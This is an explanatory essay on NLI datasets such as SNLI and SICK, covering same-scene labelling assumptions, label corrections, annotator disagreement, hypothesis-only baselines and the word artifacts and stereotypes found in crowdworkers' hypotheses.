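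The problem only appears across many pairs, and the validators judged them one at a time, so having more annotators per pair, or more careful ones, would not help. A high kappa is evidence that people understood the task and mostly agreed about the answers, but even with a kappa of 1, a model could still predict every label from the hypothesis alone.

Bowman did look for shortcuts of this kind. In his thesis he wrote that he had found no significant property that would let a model "cheat by exploiting trivial correspondences" between the sentences and the labels. He counted patterns that workers might have fallen into, such as adding "not" to a copy of the premise, and found each either too rare or too weakly tied to one label to be much use. This is a reasonable way to check for a single dominant trick, like the negations in SICK, but it could easily miss many weak cues spread over the vocabulary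 that look unimportant individually but are useful together.

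## Deciding whether two captions describe the same scene

SNLI's validators agreed as often as they did partly because their instructions told them that both sentences described one photo. Without such an assumption, many pairs have no correct label. In Bowman and colleagues' example, one sentence has a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other has a boat sinking in the Atlantic. Read literally, each sentence claims only that at least one such boat exists:

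∃*x* (*x* is a boat and *x* sank in the Pacific)

∃*y* (*y* is a boat and *y* sank in the Atlantic)

The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one". Since *x* and *y* can be different boats, both claims can be true, and the pair is neutral unless the reader assumes they are the same boat.

An inference dataset needs one rule for whether the two sentences in a pair must describe the same event, and either choice causes problems. If the sentences may describe different events, contradictions almost vanish, because both events could nearly always have happened. Only sweeping claims still rule anything out. If the sentences must describe the same event, unrelated sentences become contradictions. Bowman and colleagues give the example of Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court and somebody having a sandwich for lunch. Most people would call these unrelated, but they count as a contradiction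 under this rule because no single event is both a judicial appointment and a lunch.

Entailments can also depend on the choice. "A tourist visited New York" entails "The tourist visited the city" only if "the city" is New York.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Different events allowed | Same event required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean | A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean | neutral | contradiction |
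| Ginsburg was appointed to the Supreme Court | I had a sandwich for lunch today | neutral | contradiction |
| A tourist visited New York | A tourist visited the city | neutral | entailment |
| No boat has ever sunk in the Pacific | A boat sank in the Pacific | contradiction | contradiction |

### What a single photo settles

SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same event, which is workable because they are written as captions for one photo. A photo shows one place at one moment, so the same two dogs cannot be both running and sitting in it. The assumption would also make unrelated sentences contradict each other, such as one about a Supreme Court appointment and one about eating a sandwich. Such pairs seldom arise, because workers writing another caption for a picture of dogs have little reason to mention the Supreme Court.

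The policy still produces some labels that would look odd outside SNLI. For the caption "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people", a worker wrote the false caption "A man is driving down a lonely road", and all five votes were for contradiction. Both sentences could be true of separate scenes, but they conflict as descriptions of one picture, since a road with a crowd beside it is not lonely. A contradiction in SNLI may therefore deny something in the premise or simply describe a different scene.

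Assuming that two captions describe the same photo also doesn't fully explain the labels that workers gave. Under Young and colleagues' account of denotations, two sentences should contradict each other only if no photo fits both. But a photo of two dogs could fit both "A dog is lying in the grass" and "A dog is running", so workers who offer the second sentence as a false caption for the first are also assuming that both are about the same dog. In a footnote, Bowman and colleagues say that a worker can safely assume the dog in the grass is the most prominent thing in the photo and probably the only dog. They describe the problem as greatly reduced but not solved.

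SNLI's instructions state that the two sentences describe one photo, but workers have to assume that both sentences refer to the same people and animals. A validator who imagines that the sentences describe two different dogs will choose neutral, and may be following the instructions more literally than the other four workers who labeled the pair.

Williams and colleagues expected more trouble with MultiNLI because its premises include abstract writing, such as government documents, where no picture links the two sentences. They were surprised that this was not a major issue and that their annotators seemed to share one understanding of the task. I would read this result cautiously, though, because people probably look for a connection when one sentence was written in response to the other.

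In SICK, workers had to decide for themselves whether two sentences described the same scene, since the second was not written in response to the first.

### What SICK's workers assumed

SICK's creators made some pairs from a single sentence and meant them to conflict, for example by pairing a normalised sentence with its negated version. Workers labelled 40.9% of these pairs neutral. The subject had an indefinite article ("a man") in 72% of the neutral pairs, compared with 19% of the pairs that workers labelled contradictions.

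The use of articles in English may explain this. A speaker normally uses "a" to introduce someone new and "the" to refer to someone already mentioned. After "A fearful little boy is on a climbing wall", the sentence "A fearful little boy is on the ground" naturally suggests a second boy. People who caption photos often use "a" because each caption introduces its subject, and the normalising step left these articles in place.

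However, the 72% and 19% figures do not come from a controlled experiment. Contrasts in SICK often replace "a man" with "no man", which removes an indefinite subject but also makes the conflict easier to notice. Some of the gap may therefore come from the kind of contrast rather than from the article.

The guitar and tortilla pairs show how uneven the result was. Workers saw a contradiction only in the guitar pair, although "a man" is the subject of all four sentences. *NeuralLog* points out that either label is reasonable, depending on whether both sentences in a pair describe the same man. But SICK's labels imply one man in the first pair and two in the second. Perhaps the word "not" made people read the guitar sentence as a denial of the one before it, while "unfolding" sounded like a different man's activity.

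### Contradictions in one order only

If two sentences cannot both be true, their order makes no difference. Yet in 611 SICK pairs, most annotators saw a contradiction in only one order. Of these pairs, 603 were finally labelled neutral, and in the other 8 most annotators saw an entailment in the reverse order. The 611 pairs are 30% of those in which most annotators saw a contradiction in at least one order.

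In *Correcting Contradictions*, Kalouli and colleagues checked all 611 pairs by hand. Some contained ungrammatical or nonsensical sentences, which workers may have mentally corrected in different ways. Others looked like mistakes. For 520 pairs, the team blamed the dataset's design, especially the indefinite articles and the lack of guidance about who the sentences referred to.

The choice between "a" and "the" cannot explain every case. Workers decided that "The blond girl is dancing behind the sound equipment" contradicts "The blond girl is dancing in front of the sound equipment", but not that the second sentence contradicts the first. Both sentences use "the", so they should be about the same girl. Kalouli and colleagues suggest that some workers imagined two observers standing on different sides of the equipment.

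None of this requires any individual to have reasoned illogically, because different people judged each order. Suppose that each worker has a probability *p* of calling a pair a contradiction, whichever sentence comes first. The probability that at least three of five do so is

*q* = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

and the probability that the two orders get different verdicts is 2*q*(1 − *q*). If 60% of people see a contradiction, the verdicts will differ 43% of the time. At 80%, they will still differ 11% of the time. A pair that splits opinion will thus often look asymmetric by chance, and the 611 pairs are a rough sign of how many pairs split opinion.

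A language model can be inconsistent even when it judges both orders of a pair itself. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran five models on 93 contradictions that people with mathematical training had written for sentences from mathematical abstracts. In 49 cases, a model labelled the pair a contradiction in one order but not the other. The paper gives the total number of cases as 495, although five times 93 is 465. The rate is about one in ten with either total.

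The team says this is better than people did on SICK, but the two results are only loosely comparable. SICK's figure reflects disagreement between groups of people, and abstracts about category theory are very different from captions. The paper's models, which include GPT-4 and Claude 3, date from 2024 or earlier, so the rate doesn't show how current models perform.

### Correcting SICK's labels

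Kalouli and colleagues saw three ways to repair the asymmetric pairs. They could read the indefinite articles literally, but then nearly all the pairs would become neutral, and SICK was already short of contradictions. They could change "a" to "the", but then the dataset would no longer be SICK. They chose to ignore the articles and assume that both sentences concern the same people and the same event, which they call a "hard compromise".

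The researchers assumed that two captions described the same scene only when this seemed plausible. Each sentence had to describe a single action, and the two had to be close in meaning. They labeled "A man is getting off the car" and "A man is getting into a car" a contradiction, but not "A man is eating a banana" and "The man is not eating a banana by a tree", because only the second man is by a tree. They admit that closeness of meaning is hard to define and that annotators may judge it differently.

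The same researchers also checked the labels of the 1,513 pairs with an entailment in only one direction and the 1,651 nearly identical pairs that their dictionary-based program could label. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2019) combined the two sets in *MonaLog*, a paper on a logic-based inference program, and counted 409 changed labels among 3,016 pairs, or 13.6%.

| Original label | Corrected label | Pairs |
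|---|---|---|
| entailment | neutral | 198 |
| neutral | contradiction | 190 |
| neutral | entailment | 14 |
| entailment | contradiction | 7 |

Almost half of the changes turn a neutral pair into a contradiction, as one would expect if the original workers had often imagined two separate scenes. For example, a pair describing two girls lying on the ground and two girls sitting on the ground changed from neutral to contradiction.

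Two of the MonaLog researchers then checked the 409 changes and agreed with only 246 of them, about 60%, even though they were specialists judging short sentences about everyday scenes. They settled the remaining cases by discussion. The original labels clearly contain errors, but expert corrections are not automatically right either.

In *Curing the SICK*, Kalouli and colleagues extended the work to the whole dataset. They ran five logic-based programs on every pair and kept the original label where the programs supported it. Three team members then labelled each of the remaining 3,138 pairs by hand, which took two years. About 9% of all labels changed. Under the team's strict logical reading, 699 neutral pairs became contradictions, and the number of contradictions rose to 2,148. The true error rate could be higher than 9%, since the procedure cannot catch a mistake that the workers and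 the programs share.

The team wrote explicit rules for deciding when two sentences describe the same event. "A woman is walking" and "A man is walking" count as a contradiction, because the action is the same and the subjects are opposites. A woman walking and a woman dancing are neutral, since she may walk during the dance. A man fasting and a man eating contradict each other. These rules make the labels more consistent, but the first is a convention, since few people outside a caption dataset would think that a woman walking rules out a man walking.

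When the team trained RoBERTa, a neural language model from 2019, on the original SICK labels, it scored 90.5% on the original test labels but 83.9% on the corrected, logical ones. After training on the corrected labels, it scored 87.9% on the corrected test labels. The first model had evidently learned some of the original workers' habits, which helped it only when the test labels reflected them.

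Yanaka and Mineshima instead tried to prevent the problem while collecting new labels for a Japanese translation of SICK. They told annotators that both sentences described the same situation and required them to match the researchers' labels on ten test questions before starting. Contradictions rose from 14.7% to 16.3% of pairs, an increase of 161 pairs, far fewer than the 699 neutral pairs that Kalouli and colleagues changed.

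The two figures are not directly comparable, because translation changed some of the relations. In 242 cases, differences between the languages changed the label to neutral. Japanese does not normally mark plurals, for instance, so a sentence about cutting "a mushroom" and one about cutting "some mushrooms" no longer relate as they do in English. Even with the instruction, the annotators still disagreed on some pairs. All three chose the same label for 70.1% of the pairs, and Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, was 0.65.

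### What neutral means when there is a photo

A neutral label means that a reader can't tell from the caption alone whether the second sentence is true, though the photo would usually show it. In the puppies example, anyone looking at the photo could probably see whether the dogs are puppies and whether there is a stick.

Visual entailment, which replaces the premise with a photo, shows this difference. SNLI-VE, a 2019 dataset, pairs SNLI's hypotheses with the original Flickr30k photos and keeps SNLI's labels. In principle, most entailments and contradictions should still hold, because a hypothesis that is true of every photo fitting the caption is true of the actual photo, and likewise for one that is always false. A neutral hypothesis is true of some fitting photos and false of others, so the actual photo may make it true, make it false or leave it open. It would usually leave open whether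 a man is waiting for his wife, for example, because a photo rarely shows that.

SNLI-VE-2.0, a corrected version, reports that many of the labels inherited from SNLI were wrong and that neutral had the highest error rate. For the correction, people judged the neutral pairs again with the photo in view. SNLI's neutral labels were right for readers who had only the caption, but some became wrong in SNLI-VE because the photo supplied the missing information.

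In their earlier paper, Kalouli and colleagues suggested that dataset builders could address SICK's problem by showing annotators the photo, so that everyone knew which boy or which man the sentences referred to. They noted that this restricts a dataset to concrete, literal language. It would also turn many neutral pairs into true or false ones, unless annotators used the photo only to identify the people and ignored everything else in it, which seems difficult.

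### Noise or ambiguity

Disagreement remains even when annotators share an assumption about the scene. Dataset builders have usually treated it as noise, assuming that each pair has one true label, which individual annotators sometimes miss and a majority vote recovers. Others argue that some pairs have more than one reasonable label, and that a single gold label hides this.

*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tested whether disagreement fades as more judgements are collected, as it should if it were only noise. Fifty people judged each pair, for about 19,840 judgements in all. The pairs came from SNLI and four other datasets, according to *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020). Instead of choosing a label, people moved a slider with hidden values from −50 (the hypothesis is definitely not true) to 50 (definitely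 true).

Disagreement often persisted when the researchers collected more ratings or varied how much context people saw. On some pairs, the ratings clustered in more than one place on the scale. An average would be misleading for such a pair because it could fall at a point that hardly anyone chose. Models trained to predict a single score did not learn human-like uncertainty.

Nie and colleagues kept the three labels when they built ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 votes per pair. They could not treat disagreement itself as a sign of bad work, so they checked workers strictly in other ways. Nearly 40% of applicants failed a test of five easy pairs. Later, one pair in ten was a hidden check with a known answer, and workers who did badly on these lost access.

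The researchers measured the spread of votes by entropy, which is zero when everyone chooses the same label and rises as the votes spread out. Entropy averaged 0.80 for the SNLI pairs whose original label had only three votes out of five, and 0.31 for a sample of 100 pairs on which all five original votes had agreed. The original votes therefore predicted fairly well which pairs divide people, although there was some disagreement even on the pairs that were originally unanimous.

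ChaosNLI supports both views, for different pairs. The original vote on the headphones pair was a poor sample, and the new votes overturned it. The parachute pair split 50–50, and no number of further votes would produce a meaningful majority.

The neural models Nie and colleagues tested were close to perfect on pairs where annotators mostly agreed, and barely better than guessing where agreement was low. Most of the mistakes the models shared were on low-agreement pairs. Among the most accurate models, a higher SNLI score may therefore partly reflect better guesses about how five particular people voted.

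*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) distinguishes two sources of divided votes. People may share an interpretation but differ over how likely a hypothesis must be to count as entailed, as with wearing headphones and listening to music. Or each person may be quite certain, but about a different interpretation, as with the two boats. Either source could produce the same 60–40 split, so the vote counts alone do not show why people disagreed.

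In *Curing the SICK*, Kalouli and colleagues object to sliding scales for a related reason. People might say that "The man is painting" entails "The man is drawing" to a degree of 50%, but it is unclear what the other 50% would be. They propose recording one label for strict logic and another for common sense. For example, if a group of people is on a beach, the inference that they are near the sea is neutral in strict logic, because lakes have beaches too, but an entailment by common sense.

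The two labels differed for 307 of the 3,138 pairs that the team labelled by hand, about 10%. The team argues that people should agree completely about the logical label, but its own members reached a kappa of only 0.635 on these pairs, so asking for strict logic evidently does not remove all the ambiguity. These pairs were the difficult third of SICK, so agreement on the whole dataset was higher, at 0.835.

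Some researchers want models to predict the whole distribution of votes. *Distributed NLI* (2021) argues that when people cannot reach a consensus on a pair, the usual goal of imitating one person's judgement is badly defined. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) reports earlier work in which training on vote distributions brought models closer to human judgements and improved their accuracy on single labels. This suggests that the votes carry information, although softer labels might also help just by making a model less overconfident. The same paper calls for systems that detect when a pair is ambiguous.

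For SNLI as a whole, giving each pair a single label is still fairly well justified. Only 1,514 of the 10,000 development pairs had a bare three-vote majority, and for most of the rest a vote probably gives the right answer. Disagreement is hardest to dismiss as noise in those 1,514 pairs and in SICK's contrasting pairs, where people answered different questions because nobody had told them which to answer. Better instructions can fix some of this disagreement, but not in cases like the parachute example.

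Concentrating on the divided pairs also saves money. Nie and colleagues paid up to $0.50 for ten judgements, so 100 judgements cost about $5 per pair. At that rate, relabelling all 20,000 development and test pairs would cost around $100,000, more than three times the rough cost of writing SNLI. Relabelling only the 1,514 close calls in the development set would cost about $7,600.

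## Testing whether the hypothesis alone gives the label away

In 2018, three research groups independently checked whether a program could work out SNLI's labels from the hypotheses alone.

The test relies on the three labels describing relations between two sentences. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, gives the example hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool". A premise with two boys swimming in the pool entails it, a premise with two girls playing basketball is neutral, and a premise with two women swimming in the pool contradicts it. Without a premise, the hypothesis has no label, so a program that is given only hypotheses should do no better than the majority-class baseline.

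### Running the test on SNLI

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the general procedure. For SNLI it goes like this:

1. Delete the premise from every training and test pair, keeping the hypothesis and its label.
2. Train a new classifier from scratch on the training hypotheses.
3. Measure its accuracy on the test hypotheses.
4. Compare the result with the majority-class baseline, which is 34.3%.

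Tsuchiya used a Naive Bayes classifier, one of the simplest methods available. For a hypothesis with words *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it picks the label *y* that gives the largest value of

*P*(*y*) × *P*(*x*₁ | *y*) × *P*(*x*₂ | *y*) × … × *P*(*x*ₙ | *y*)

*P*(*y*) is how common the label is in the training set, and *P*(*x* | *y*) is how common the word is in hypotheses with that label. The classifier ignores word order and does not represent meaning.

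Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, ran this test with fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier that counts single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Bowman, who had led the work on SNLI, was a co-author. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, adapted InferSent, a neural network that reads the words in order. Feng and colleagues later repeated the test with BERT, a larger neural model already trained on a great deal of other text.

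| Classifier | Study | Accuracy on SNLI hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | – | 34.3% |
| Naive Bayes | Tsuchiya | 63.3% |
| fastText | Gururangan and colleagues | 67.0% |
| InferSent | Poliak and colleagues | 69.0% |
| BERT | Feng and colleagues | 70.1% |

All four classifiers nearly double the baseline. Naive Bayes achieves about four fifths of BERT's gain, so most of the information must lie in the choice of individual words. The problem affects all three labels. Tsuchiya's classifier labelled 68% of the entailments correctly, and 61% of both the neutral pairs and the contradictions.

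In their original paper, Bowman and colleagues reported 77.6% for their best neural network, which was given both sentences. That is 43 points above the majority-class baseline but less than 9 points above Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only model. Poliak and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every new model with the same model given only the hypotheses.

A high hypothesis-only score shows that a model could score well on the dataset without doing inference, but not that any particular model given both sentences does so. Checking that takes other experiments, such as comparing a model's accuracy on the Easy subset, the test pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right, with its accuracy on the Hard subset, the pairs that the classifier gets wrong.

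### Ten datasets made in three ways

SNLI's hypotheses probably give the label away because workers wrote them to match it. Poliak and colleagues tested this by running their model on ten datasets, which they grouped by how the data was made. In elicited datasets, such as SNLI and MultiNLI, a person wrote each hypothesis with a label in mind. In judged datasets, such as SICK, hypotheses came from rules or programs and people only labelled the pairs. Recast datasets are automatic conversions of data from other language tasks.

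The last column of this table gives the share of the majority-class baseline's errors that the hypothesis-only model avoided. This makes datasets with different baselines easier to compare.

| Dataset | Group | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Majority-class baseline | Baseline errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 69.0% | 34.3% | 53% |
| MultiNLI (development set) | elicited | 55.5% | 35.5% | 31% |
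| SciTail (school science) | judged | 66.6% | 60.0% | 16% |
| JOCI (common sense) | judged | 62.6% | 57.3% | 13% |
| SICK | judged | 56.9% | 56.9% | 0 |
| MPE (four captions as premise) | judged | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0 |
| ADD-1 (added adjectives) | judged | 85.3% | 85.3% | 0 |
| SPR (roles in events) | recast | 86.6% | 65.4% | 61% |
| FN+ (paraphrases) | recast | 61.1% | 57.5% | 9% |
| DPR (pronouns) | recast | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |

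The grouping predicts part of the pattern. Both elicited datasets have large gains, and all four datasets with no gain are judged or recast. But some judged datasets do have gains, and by the measure in the last column SPR is worse than SNLI, though nobody wrote its hypotheses to fit a label. On SPR, the hypothesis-only model even beat the best published result, 80.6%, from a system that had the premises.

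Poliak and colleagues found different causes for the other gains. Many SPR hypotheses say that something in a sentence was aware, sentient or in motion, and general knowledge is often enough to label them. "Experts were sentient" is probably true and "The campaign was sentient" is false, whatever the premise. The team doesn't regard this as cheating in the same sense, since a model that can do this has learned something about the world, but it is not inference from a premise.

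FN+ was made by replacing words with automatically generated paraphrases, and bad paraphrases often produced broken sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 200 hypotheses by hand. Of those that the model correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed. The model had apparently learned to associate bad grammar with the "not entailed" label.

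On SICK, the hypothesis-only model scored 56.87%, exactly the baseline for always answering neutral. Tsuchiya's Naive Bayes classifier also failed to beat that baseline. It answered neutral for 4,919 of the 4,927 test pairs. Of its other eight answers, three were correct, and three were wrong where neutral would have been correct.

Tsuchiya attributes the difference between SICK and SNLI to how people made the sentences, since the two datasets describe similar scenes in similar words. This is plausible, and SICK also reuses many sentences in several pairs, which makes it harder for a sentence to signal one label. However, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the SICK classifier learned from 4,500 pairs and the SNLI classifier from about 549,000, and weak cues are hard to learn from a few thousand examples. SICK also has other strong cues, such as negation and shared words, which a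 program can detect mainly by comparing the two sentences.

### Two ways to measure a word

To find out which words give SNLI's labels away, researchers use two closely related measures. Poliak and colleagues calculate the probability of a label *l* given that the hypothesis contains a word *w*:

*p*(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*)

If a word has nothing to do with the label, each of SNLI's three labels should apply to about one third of the hypotheses containing that word. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, counted words in 133,629 SNLI training pairs. "Sleeping" appeared in 1,747 hypotheses, and 84% of them were contradictions.

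Gururangan and colleagues use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(*w*, *l*) = ln [ *p*(*w*, *l*) / (*p*(*w*) × *p*(*l*)) ]

Since *p*(*w*, *l*) / *p*(*w*) is *p*(*l* | *w*), PMI is the logarithm of the ratio of *p*(*l* | *w*) to the label's overall share. For "sleeping" and contradiction, this is ln(0.84 / 0.333), or about 0.92. A PMI of zero means no association, and a negative value means the word is rarer than expected with that label.

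Both measures can exaggerate the importance of rare words. "Humans" appears in only 128 of the same hypotheses, but 95% of those 128 are entailments, so its PMI with entailment is 1.05, higher than that of "sleeping". Gururangan and colleagues reduce this problem with add-100 smoothing, adding 100 to the raw counts before calculating PMI. This pulls every word towards an even split between labels, and rare words move furthest.

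| Word and label | Hypotheses with the word | *p*(*l* \| *w*) | PMI without smoothing | PMI with 100 added to each label's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sleeping", contradiction | 1,747 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| "Humans", entailment | 128 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.44 |

After smoothing, "sleeping" ranks well above "Humans". Poliak and colleagues handle the same problem more simply. They set a minimum *p*(*l* | *w*) and rank the words that meet it by frequency.

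Even "sleeping" has little effect on overall accuracy. It occurs in 1.3% of hypotheses, so a program that answered "contradiction" whenever it appeared and otherwise guessed at random would gain about 0.7 points over random guessing. For each label, Proebsting and Poliak list the ten most frequent words with a *p*(*l* | *w*) of at least 0.8. Together, these thirty words appear in at most 5.4% of the hypotheses. When the researchers limited Naive Bayes to the ten most informative words, it barely beat the majority-class baseline.

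With the full vocabulary, the same method reached 64%. Most of its accuracy must therefore come from many words that each favour one label only moderately, combined across a sentence. Bowman's early search for shortcuts could easily miss such cues.

Combinations of words can be stronger cues than single words. *HypoNLI* (2020) looked for patterns that occur at least 500 times in SNLI's training set. It found that 97.5% of hypotheses with "dog" followed by "sleeping" are contradictions, and 95.6% of those with "A sad" are neutral.

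### How workers wrote each kind of sentence

One SNLI premise, "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", illustrates the main habits:

| Label | Hypothesis | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Remove detail |
| neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Add a purpose |
| contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Negate something |

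To write an entailment, workers usually made the caption less specific. They changed "dog" to "animal", "guitar" to "instrument" and "beach" to "outdoors". They replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least", and men and women with "people" or "humans". In an example from a poster by Gururangan and colleagues, "Some men and boys are playing frisbee in a grassy area" became "People play frisbee outdoors".

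Workers also shortened captions. Gururangan and colleagues found that 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven tokens or fewer, and that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones.

To write a neutral sentence, workers added something plausible that the caption didn't mention. Typical words include adjectives such as "tall", "sad" and "professional", superlatives such as "first" and "favorite", and words that supply a backstory, such as "birthday", "vacation" and "winning". Workers also gave reasons and purposes. For a caption about excited female athletes in a huddle, one wrote "They are huddled together because they are working together".

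These additions make neutral hypotheses longer, with a median of nine tokens. About half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Length alone is therefore a useful clue for a classifier.

To write contradictions, workers relied on a few strategies that fit many captions. One was negation, with words like "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". For a caption about a man in a red cap painting a bridge, a worker wrote "Nobody wears a cap". Another was to give the person an incompatible activity, most often sleeping. Workers also used "naked" to contradict any description of clothes and swapped dogs for cats, turning three dogs on a racetrack into three cats.

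Poliak and colleagues looked at the ten most frequent words that strongly indicated contradiction in their sample. Three were forms of "sleep", and four others, "Nobody", "alone", "no" and "empty", indicated the absence of people or things. They concluded that workers often avoided writing contradictions that required careful attention to the premise. The instructions gave workers no reason to look for subtle contradictions.

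### Photos, instructions and shortcuts

These patterns have at least three sources, and a dataset builder would need a different remedy for each.

Some of these cues reflect what people photograph. Flickr photos show a lot of outdoor activity, so a hypothesis that says "outdoors" is often true. Bowman and colleagues noticed this in 2015, when a classifier trained on only 100 examples had already learned to infer "outside" from "playing". The photos also show many dogs, which probably explains why cats appear in contradictions. MultiNLI supports this explanation, because its premises don't come from photos and its strongest entailment words are different, including "some", "something" and "various".

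Other patterns can be traced to the only example in SNLI's instructions, the caption about two dogs in a field. "Animal" and "outdoors" appear in its sample entailment, and they became two of the words most strongly associated with entailment. Its sample neutral sentence includes "to catch a stick", and purpose clauses like this became a sign of neutral sentences. Its sample contradiction mentions a couch, and Proebsting and Poliak found that 81% of the hypotheses with "couch" are contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues think the example "likely primed" the workers.

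That seems probable, but nobody in these studies collected hypotheses with a different example to see whether the words changed. The effect of the example is also hard to separate from the effect of the photos' content, because a couch would be a convenient contradiction for outdoor scenes even if the instructions had never mentioned one.

The remaining patterns look like shortcuts. Workers were paid per task, so a formula that worked for nearly any caption saved them time. The sample contradiction contains no negation and nobody asleep, so neither the photos' content nor the instructions fully explain why workers used "nobody" and "sleeping".

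Better instructions would not remove every cue, however, because some follow from the labels themselves. A vague sentence is true of more photos than a detailed one, so it is more likely to be entailed. A sentence that adds a detail tends to be both longer and neutral. Gururangan and colleagues say the problem is that general words appear too often under one label.

### Stereotypes in the hypotheses

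Asking people to invent a likely detail about a stranger also invites stereotypes. In *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017) used PMI to measure how strongly words in a hypothesis are associated with words in its premise. This helped them separate any stereotypes already in the captions from those the workers added. Workers saw only the caption, so any extra association in the hypotheses must come from them.

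The clearest patterns concerned gender. When the premise mentioned women, workers were unusually likely to write about husbands and gossip, and "woman" was associated with "hairdresser". Premises about men were associated with engineers in neutral hypotheses, and with workers and computers in entailments. Girls were associated with cheerleaders, dolls and slumber parties, and boys with fighting and sports leagues.

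PMI favours rare words here too, so the lists include misspellings such as "wemon". Some stereotypical words near the top, including "receptionist" for women and "supervisors" for men, did not pass the test of statistical significance, though the words above did. Proebsting and Poliak later found similar patterns by instead counting words that occur together within the same hypothesis. Words for women occurred with makeup, knitting and yoga, and words for men with wrestling, suits and chess.

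Gender stereotypes seemed strongest in neutral hypotheses. Rudinger and colleagues suggest that workers asked for something that "might be true" are free to write whatever comes to mind. A neutral label doesn't mean that the stereotype is true, but the researchers worry that a model might treat neutral statements as equally likely to be true or false, which would be unfair to groups that are negatively stereotyped.

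The patterns for race, ethnicity and nationality were weaker, partly because workers often contradicted a caption by changing the person's race or nationality. The words most associated with one group were therefore often the names of other groups. But individual examples could be much worse than you would expect from the averages. For a caption about Muslim worshippers walking towards Mecca, a worker wrote "The Muslims are terrorists" as the neutral sentence. For a caption about an African American man looking at meat outside a building, a worker wrote as the contradiction that a black man is in jail.

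Validation was no safeguard here, since a sentence can be offensive and correctly labelled.

### What a low score leaves open

High accuracy from a hypothesis-only classifier reveals a problem with a dataset, but low accuracy does not prove that the dataset is sound. Feng and colleagues demonstrate this with an artificial version of SNLI. They made three copies of each pair, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. Each hypothesis then appears equally often with all three labels, so no hypothesis-only model can beat chance. A model that also reads the premise can score 100% without any inference.

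Testing the premise alone would expose that trick, so the researchers built another version in which the label depends on both sentences. They added a code word to each premise and hypothesis, and the pair of code words determined the label. For example, A with B meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction and A with D meant neutral. Each code word appears equally often with every label, so neither sentence's code word reveals the label by itself.

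SNLI contains natural patterns of this kind. When Feng and colleagues gave their BERT classifier the last noun of the premise along with the hypothesis, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. It correctly classified 15% of the pairs that the hypothesis-only version had got wrong. One was "The young boy is crying", which contradicts a premise in which he smiles at the camera. The only premise word the model saw was "camera", but people in the training captions often smile at cameras, and workers often contradicted those captions by writing that somebody was crying.

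Researchers still use a low hypothesis-only score as evidence of a dataset's quality. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two 27-billion-parameter language models scored between 21% and 29% when given only the hypotheses, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. The paper takes this as a sign that the dataset is robust against simple artefacts.

The result is only partly reassuring. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of a label's predictions that are right with the share of its examples that the model finds. If the F1 score is an average over three equally common labels, a model that always answers neutral gets about 17%, although its accuracy is 33%. A score below chance may therefore mean only that the models kept giving the same answer when they had no premise. The models also could not have learned patterns peculiar to SEA-NLI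 unless the team first trained them on its hypotheses, as the standard test requires.

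## Testing for cues in the comparison of the two sentences

Hypothesis-only classifiers gained nothing on SICK, but a program given both sentences can label most of the dataset correctly from surface features. Lai and Hockenmaier (2014) showed this in *Illinois-LH* with the system that won the 2014 competition. One of its features records whether either sentence contains "not", "no" or "nobody". With only this feature, a classifier labelled 86.4% of the contradictions correctly and reached 61.0% accuracy overall, about four points above the majority-class baseline of 56.7%.

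A hypothesis-only classifier has no access to a "not" in the premise, but it could use one in the hypothesis. Neither Tsuchiya's classifier nor the one Poliak and colleagues trained did so, probably because there was little to gain. Even with both sentences available, the flag adds only those four points, because many pairs with a negation are neutral.

### What each feature contributes

The full system has 137 features. Its classifier learns a weight for every combination of feature and label, then picks the label with the highest total. Besides the negation flag, the most important simple feature is word overlap:

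overlap = |*W*₁ ∩ *W*₂| / |*W*₁ ∪ *W*₂|

*W*₁ and *W*₂ are the sets of words in the two sentences, without common words such as "the" and "is". "The man is stirring the sauce for the chicken" and the same sentence with "not" added share four of five words, an overlap of 0.8. Other features come from aligning the sentences and comparing the phrases left over, or from looking up synonyms and more general words in a dictionary. Two groups measure how similar phrases are by how they are used in the Flickr30k captions. This probably helped on SICK, since half of its original sentence pairs are captions for photos in that collection.

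Lai and Hockenmaier trained versions of the system with different features and tested them on SICK's trial data, a small set separate from the final test. These are the most informative results:

| Features | Overall | Neutral | Entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation flag only | 61.0% | 85.4% | 0% | 86.4% |
| Word overlap only | 65.0% | 82.9% | 63.8% | 0% |
| Overlap and more general words | 66.8% | 84.0% | 68.0% | 0% |
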